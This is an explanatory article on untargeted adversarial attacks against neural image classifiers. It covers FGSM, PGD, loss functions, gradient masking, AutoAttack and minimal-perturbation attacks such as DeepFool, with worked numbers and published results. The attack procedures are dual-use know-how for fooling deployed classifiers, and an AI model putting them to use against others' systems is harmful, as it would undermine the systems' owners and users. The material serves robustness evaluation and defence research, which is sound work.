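# Untargeted adversarial examples against image classifiers: how the perturbations are found and why they transfer

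## What an untargeted adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a neural classifier (a network that sorts images into categories) gives it a wrong label, while a person still sees the same thing in it. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. If the picture shows a pig, for example, the attack succeeds whether the classifier labels it "airliner", "sheep" or "teapot". A targeted attack has to produce one specific label that the attacker chose beforehand.

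The perturbations often look like faint noise, but Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that random noise rarely has the same effect. Attackers calculate the perturbations, usually from a classifier's own weights, using the same gradient-based methods that trained it.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), so adjacent levels differ by 1/255.

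The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

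where zᵢ is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest one. Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Softmax turns these into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the largest logit already settles the label.

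The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the true label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. The loss here is 0.42 if the image shows a cat and 2.32 if it shows a fox.

### The input gradient

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. This requires the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The list of these rates is the gradient, and backpropagation computes all of it in one backward pass, starting at the loss and applying the chain rule layer by layer. At each layer, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's weights and that layer's input, which is the output of the previous layer.

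The input gradient contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation computes it by continuing past the first layer's weights to that layer's input, a step that training doesn't need. Slightly increasing the pixel values with positive entries and decreasing those with negative entries raises the loss.

The sweep first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy, this is the probability of that class, with 1 subtracted for the true class. For the cat image this gives −0.34 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, so the loss rises fastest if the cat score falls and the other two rise, dog more than fox. The rest of the sweep uses these values to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel.

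Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, wrote out the whole chain for a small two-class network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit k, hₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is its weight in the final sum. The formula also shows why a gradient attack can stall even when the classifier can be fooled. When g is very close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) is nearly zero, so the gradient is too small to guide the search. Biggio and colleagues met this problem when testing detectors of malicious PDF files. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool than support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, because the search stopped after a few steps. Once they added a term that pulled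 the search towards legitimate files, the search continued and the networks proved easier to evade.

### The formal problem

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation. The untargeted problem is then:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all δ

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

Mądry and colleagues compare this formulation with ordinary training. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights while the images stay fixed, and the attack raises the same loss by changing the image while the weights stay fixed. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks that carry over from one model to another, still starts from this formulation.

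The first condition caps ‖δ‖, some measure of the perturbation's size, at a budget ε that the tester chooses. The second keeps every pixel between black and full intensity, so that the result is a valid image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that images with 8 bits per pixel discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. Saving an image in such a format can therefore erase part of a very small perturbation.

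The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, which is a top label other than y. A higher loss usually makes a wrong label more likely, but not always. For an image of a cat, probabilities of 0.40 for cat and 0.30 for each of two other classes give a loss of 0.92 and the right label. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0, in the same order, give a lower loss of 0.80 but the wrong label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, avoid this mismatch by maximising the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the true class, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

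The classifier must also label the original image correctly. Otherwise a perturbation of zero counts as a successful attack, and a mediocre classifier looks fragile because of its ordinary errors.

Alternatively, one can look for the smallest δ that changes the label. Its size is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Biggio and Roli think the smallest perturbation is useful for measuring a classifier's sensitivity but doesn't model an attacker well. An attacker who can change an image by up to ε has no reason to stop at the first error. An image that has only just crossed the boundary is also fragile, because a slight adjustment of the classifier's threshold is enough to correct its label.

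### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is straight-line distance.

Suppose an image of three grey pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), is changed to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90). The perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0), with an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. If all three pixels change by 0.04 instead, the L∞ norm is still 0.04, but the L2 norm rises to about 0.07. An L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by the full ε, whereas under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others.

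In a real image, a perturbation's L2 norm can be much larger than its L∞ norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each changes by 16/255, the L∞ budget that Wang and colleagues use in their tests, the L2 norm is about 24. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret ε, since some papers use a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Other papers report the root mean square change, which divides the sum of squared changes by the number of pixel values before taking the root.

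Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the side can produce a large perturbation under both norms, even though the photograph looks the same. How visible a perturbation is also depends on the image. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an L∞ change of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which remain easy to read because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. A change of that size would be obvious in a photograph. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) accept that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, but they use the norms because earlier work did. The main argument for the norms is still that they make results comparable across papers.

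### Why any wrong label is easier than a chosen one

In the targeted problem, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises loss(x + δ, t) under the same limits. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success. The reverse does not hold, because with 1,000 classes an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack must produce t.

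We can picture the image as a point with the regions of other classes around it, some near and some far. An untargeted attacker crosses whichever boundary is closest, while a targeted attacker must reach the region of t, which may lie well beyond the budget. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful than targeted ones and leave them out of their experiments.

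An untargeted attack is less powerful than a targeted one in the sense that the attacker achieves less. A classifier that resists untargeted attacks within some perturbation budget also resists targeted attacks within that budget, so the untargeted test is stricter for a defender. Most of the errors behind a high untargeted success rate may be mild, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. With only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same.

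In the security literature, Biggio and Roli call untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific", because a "targeted" attack in that field can also mean one aimed at a particular user.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the attacked model's own weights and gradients. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but an attacker does not need that data to compute the input gradient. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, but testers assume it because they want to know how the model performs in the worst case.

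A query-based attack has no access to the model's weights. It searches for a perturbation by sending the model many images and using the scores or labels it returns.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and then tries the altered image on a different model, the victim. The perturbation transfers if the victim also misclassifies the image. The surrogate can be a network anyone can download or one the attacker trained for the purpose. In the simplest version, the attacker never queries the victim before the final attempt, so they cannot correct a perturbation that would fail.

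### The images and networks in the experiments

Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers often scale to 224 by 224 pixels. An attack's success on MNIST may be poor evidence that it will work on photographs, as the earlier example of the 0.25 budget suggests.

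Most of the networks are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, VGG-16 or Inception-v3, slides small filters across the image, so each filter detects the same pattern at every position. A vision transformer, such as ViT or Swin, cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them using weights it computes for each image, a mechanism called attention. Current tests of transfer cover both families. For example, Wang and colleagues make their perturbations on ResNet-50 by default and test them on three other convolutional networks, four transformers and several defended models.

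### The discovery

In 2004, researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter, a simple kind of classifier. Some specialists hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool, but in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool them. Biggio and colleagues, who worked in computer security, attacked PDF detectors and also altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a support vector machine classified it as a 7. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label and, according to Biggio and Roli, expected the object or its background to change visibly. Instead, the changes were almost invisible for every image they tried on every network they studied. They named the altered images "adversarial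 examples".

They found that many of the same altered images fooled networks with a different number of layers, though they had also assumed that the exact perturbation would be a chance result of one training run. A smaller number fooled a network trained on a separate half of the data. Biggio and colleagues had seen a milder form of this when attacks computed on a surrogate, trained on just 100 files, evaded the real detector nearly as often as attacks computed on the detector itself. Neither group could explain why it happened. Attackers can exploit transfer without knowing its cause, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues had collected more than a hundred published methods that do so.

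## Finding a perturbation within a fixed limit

The quickest attack takes a single step away from the original image, in the direction that raises the loss most. Close to the image, the loss is nearly a linear function of the perturbation:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the input gradient's entry for pixel value i, and n is the number of pixel values. This is the first-order expansion of the loss. It is accurate for very small perturbations and becomes less accurate as they grow.

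### The best single step

Under an L∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. In short:

δ = ε · sign(g)

This step raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues named this approach the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the step pushes a pixel below 0 or above 1, the attacker sets it to the nearest valid value.

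Under an L2 limit, all the pixel values share one budget. The sum equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation, so it is largest when the two point the same way:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient is (0.30, −0.10, 0.02) and ε is 0.04. The L∞ step is (0.04, −0.04, 0.04), which raises the approximate loss by 0.017. The L2 step is about (0.038, −0.013, 0.003), which raises it by 0.013 and changes the first pixel much more than the others.

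### Why tiny changes add up

Consider a linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For a colour image with 150,528 values, let every weight be either 0.001 or −0.001, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value by ε moves the score by only 0.00003. But if every change has the same sign as its weight, they all push the score the same way, and the total shift is:

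150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The aligned shift grows with n and the random shift with √n, so the aligned shift is √n ≈ 388 times larger, although both perturbations have the same L∞ norm and the same L2 norm. A shift of 4.7 is also large for a logit. In the earlier three-class example, the cat's logit was only 1.0 above the dog's.

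Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to argue that adversarial examples come from linear behaviour rather than from the extreme nonlinearity that researchers had suspected. They reasoned that a linear model with enough inputs has adversarial examples, and that deep networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly. (They also used the sum to explain transfer, which a later section covers.) Random signs cancel in the sum, which also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits. Training it with random changes of ±ε to each pixel only lowered this to 86.2%, whereas a similar network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

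The 89.4% error rate was for a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST with ε = 0.25. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. With the same ε, softmax regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9%. For a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM step is the exact optimum because the loss depends only on a linear score. FGSM raised the error rate of one such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

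These results show that a linear step is often enough to fool a deep network, but not that it is the best one. With a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of their ImageNet images using a single FGSM step, and on 99.6% using ten smaller steps.

### Taking many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the multi-step version, which they called the basic iterative method. Other papers call it I-FGSM. It works as follows:

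1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and change every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Because the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, the linear approximation only has to hold over a distance of α instead of ε. With pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps. For ε = 8, this gives 10 steps, two more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the limit.

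"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared FGSM with an iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception-v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, ε = 2. Larger budgets barely reduced accuracy further until ε passed 32. By ε = 128, accuracy was close to zero, but the noise had also made the images unrecognisable to people. The iterative method produced stronger attacks at every budget below 48. FGSM probably plateaus because its single long step ends far from the point where the attacker measured the gradient.

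### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update but started from a random point within the limit. The attack is known as projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇loss(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the limit with the nearest one inside it. Under L∞, this is the clipping in step 3 above. If ε is 0.03 and a pixel starts at 0.50, the projection sets it to 0.53 when a step takes it to 0.535. Under L2, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient instead. If the perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

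The attacker also has to choose a step size. If the steps are too small, the search may never get far from its starting point, and if they are too large, it jumps over the best points. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 or 20 steps of 2, with ε = 8, both measured on the 0–255 pixel scale.

A fixed step size can also make a pixel move back and forth across its best value. In ordinary gradient methods, steps shrink near a maximum because the gradient does. Taking only the gradient's sign discards its size, so each pixel keeps moving by the full α. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *The Power of Decaying Steps* and recommend shrinking the steps as the attack proceeds.

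The random start lets the attacker run PGD several times from different points and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool (adversarial training). The table gives the network's accuracy against attacks that use increasing amounts of computation, all with ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
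| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Anyone who had tested this network with FGSM alone would have put its error rate at 4.4%, when it is at least 10.7%.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network. PGD reduced its accuracy to 45.8% in 2017, and a much more varied attack reduced the accuracy of a public version to 44.0% in 2020. But agreement between restarts is generally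 weak evidence, because every run uses the same loss and the same network's gradients. If those gradients are uninformative, all the runs can fail in the same way.

### Which loss to climb

Most attacks climb the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the image is:

Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ (over the wrong classes i) − (1 − p_y)∇z_y

If the classifier is very confident, the weights pᵢ and 1 − p_y are all tiny, which makes the gradient small. A small gradient alone does no harm, because the sign step uses only the sign of each entry. But if the entries are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, their signs are zero too, and the pixels don't change.

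Rescaling the logits is enough to cause this. Multiplying the logits from the cat example by 200 turns 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 into 400, 200 and 20. The classifier still gives every image the same label, but the probability of "dog" is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, so every weight in the formula is zero and PGD stays where it started.

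*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero. An attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the paper's full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

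The main alternative to cross-entropy is the logit margin that Biggio and Roli preferred, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Its gradient, ∇z_max − ∇z_y, contains no probabilities, so it doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident. However, the margin uses only one wrong class at a time. The two losses give similar results on a network with well-behaved gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

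Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example above, the gap is 200, so the logits return to 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The analysis covers both vanishing values and rounding errors, which can flip the sign of a gradient entry and so move its pixel the wrong way.

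### When gradients hide adversarial examples

If an attack fails, either there is no adversarial example within the limit or the search missed it. A classifier masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all supposedly effective against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' perturbation limits.

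In some of the defences, one operation had no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The defence's developers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, and the new attack reduced it to 0%. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

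Other defences added randomness. One randomly resized each image and padded its edges before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. Its developers had thought an attack over many random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples at every step, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

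A third group of defences put a long computation in front of the classifier that makes gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend used a generative model (a network that has learned what natural images look like) to clean up each image. Its reported accuracy was 46%, but the attack reduced it to 9%. The defence that only partly failed also cleaned images with a generative model, and the attack succeeded on 45% of digits.

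Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
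- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A well-run white-box attack should show none of these signs, since it can do everything the weaker attack can. The third sign can expose an impossible result without a new experiment. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, although a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey.

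Networks trained only on FGSM images often learn to resist that single step while nearby adversarial examples remain. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a perturbation budget of 8/255 labelled 84.9% of unaltered images correctly, but none under a strong set of attacks. With a budget of 4/255, a network trained the same way still labelled 61.6% correctly under those attacks. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

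The signs don't catch every case, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, and they can also appear mildly in a sound defence. When Croce and Hein tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, its accuracy was 89.8% under a gradient attack with five random restarts and 88.6% under a gradient-free attack, which suggests that some masking remains even in that network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned the advice of that period into a checklist but described its items as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) tried to automate the diagnosis with six indicators computed while the attack runs, and identified two previously unknown failures that affected many popular attack implementations.

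### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could report accuracies much too high, because attacks seemed to need tuning for each defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four.

The first component, Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, corrects for badly chosen step sizes. The attack starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points (steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a 100-step run). If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising at the current step size, the attack halves the step size and returns to the image that produced the highest loss. It also carries over part of each previous step, a form of momentum.

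The second component is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which deals with vanishing gradients. In its untargeted form, for three or more classes, it is:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat example, this loss is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives −(400 − 200)/(400 − 20), which is also −0.53, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn, though any wrong label still counts as a success. On some CIFAR-10 defences, accuracy was more than 11 percentage points lower under the targeted version than under the untargeted one.

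In Croce and Hein's comparison across 43 networks, changing the loss reduced accuracy more than changing the step size did. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8%, and APGD left 54.0%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced this to 48.5%.

The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary instead of maximizing a loss within the limit. It still uses the gradients of the logits, but it sometimes works when gradient masking makes PGD fail. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help.

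The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks after an attack by each component. The networks use defences by Pang, Chan, Xiao and Mądry and their respective colleagues. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
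| Chan and colleagues | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

Each component except targeted DLR fails badly on at least one of these networks. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack outperforms all three gradient-based attacks, which is one of the warning signs above.

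Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. In 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining network, whose developers had run PGD with 180 restarts, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Croce and Hein also tested six networks with random components, averaging the gradient over 20 passes where the randomness mattered, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. They tested three of these networks at two budgets each, and accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests.

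### The standard test in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the accepted white-box test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended classifiers, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the same four components as the 2020 version. Researchers also use the components to check for gradient masking. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack was weaker than every gradient attack on its networks, as expected if the gradients are sound.

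Testing with PGD alone can overstate a network's robustness. One of the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 51.3% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD but only 42.4% against AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255. A robust accuracy measured only with PGD could therefore be several percentage points too high, even if the test is otherwise sound.

The most common complaint about AutoAttack is that it is slow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that running it often takes longer than training the network. Some researchers therefore use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, tests a quarter of the images and takes 40 steps instead of 100. Its networks can still be compared with one another, but using fewer and shorter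 attacks tends to overstate accuracy, so its figures aren't comparable with those from the full test.

The logit margin has two parts, the highest wrong logit and the true logit. If one part has a much larger gradient than the other, it determines nearly every step, and the search can miss adversarial examples. This problem, known as imbalanced gradients, can occur even when no part of the network blocks the gradient. To address this, the Margin Decomposition attack first follows the gradient of one part alone and then switches to the full margin. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), it outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

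Xie and colleagues kept this two-stage procedure but replaced the logits with probabilities, so the attack increases p_max − p_y, the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. The gradient of this loss is a weighted mixture of the gradients for an untargeted attack and for a targeted attack on the strongest wrong class. The attack consistently beat other single attacks on 29 of the leaderboard's top networks. They also tested ImageNet networks on a million images and found that the results differed substantially from those on the usual small test set, so the measured accuracy depends on the images chosen, even with a perfect attack.

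The most serious failure so far comes from a defence that gives the network a second, "dummy" output for each class and trains it to send adversarial examples there. When the network picks the dummy output for "cat", the system reports "cat". An attack that lowers the ordinary cat logit will usually raise the dummy one, so the final label stays correct. To fool the system, an attack must make some other class outscore both cat outputs, which AutoAttack's losses aren't designed to do.

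Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lowered both outputs together. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a leading defence of this kind had 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 29.5% under DAWA. Nothing was wrong with the defence's gradients, so a tester looking only for masking could have missed the problem. Athalye and colleagues had already called for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after studying the defence, and Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test. A high AutoAttack score is good evidence of robustness for a conventional, adversarially trained classifier, but much weaker evidence for a defence with an unusual output or an extra processing stage.

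AutoAttack can be too strong for comparing ordinary classifiers. Ten plain gradient steps already fool ResNet-50 on nearly every image at a limit of 16/255, so a stronger attack can't show whether one such network is much more fragile than another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, instead uses a mixture of FGSM and PGD as its main test. A tester can also lower the limit until the networks' scores separate, or measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

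## Finding the smallest perturbation, and how small it is

The search for the smallest perturbation reverses the problem, insisting on an error and minimising the size:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ

subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

The sizes of the images' smallest perturbations together give the network's accuracy at every perturbation budget. If a network labels four images correctly and their smallest perturbations have sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, its accuracy on them is 75% at a budget of 0.015, 50% at 0.03 and 25% at 0.05.

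The smallest perturbation is hard to find because the predicted label jumps from one class to another, which leaves no gradient to follow. An attack therefore has to replace the requirement that the label change with a smoother condition. On a deep network, no such attack is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The size of the perturbation it does find is an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, so a poor attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

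### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label t and moved the condition into the function they were minimising:

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises the perturbation's size. If c is too high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the optimiser reaches t with a larger perturbation than necessary. They therefore solved the problem for many values of c, looking for the smallest perturbation that still produced t. (The paper describes this as finding the minimum c, but because c multiplies the size here, the right choice is the largest c that still produces t.) For each value, they used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves.

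This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a deep network's loss isn't, so the result is only an approximation. The attack is also targeted. In the best-known examples, which fooled the ImageNet network AlexNet, every altered image was labeled "ostrich". An untargeted attacker would have to run the attack once for every wrong label.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an untargeted attack from a case that has an exact answer. Take a classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w · x + b, which gives one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is flat, and the shortest way to it runs at right angles, along w:

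δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, and ‖w‖₂² is 25, so the smallest perturbation is −8/25 · (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), with length 1.6. It moves x to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero.

The smallest perturbation depends on the norm. For the L∞ norm, the attacker changes both values by the same amount, |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 8/7, or about 1.14, which is less than the largest change in the L2 solution, 1.28.

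The boundary of a deep network is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current image, takes the step above, and repeats. With many classes, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each wrong class k, compute the logit gap z_y − z_k and the gradient difference w_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y.
2. Estimate the distance to that class as the gap divided by ‖w_k‖₂.
3. Step to the nearest estimated boundary, by adding (z_y − z_k) · w_k / ‖w_k‖₂² to the image.
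4. Repeat until the label changes, then multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

The last multiplication pushes the image past the boundary, because the formula only estimates the step needed to reach it. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, suppose the gradient difference has length 2 for dog and 5 for fox. The estimated distances are then 1.0/2 = 0.5 and 1.9/5 = 0.38, so DeepFool moves the image toward fox.

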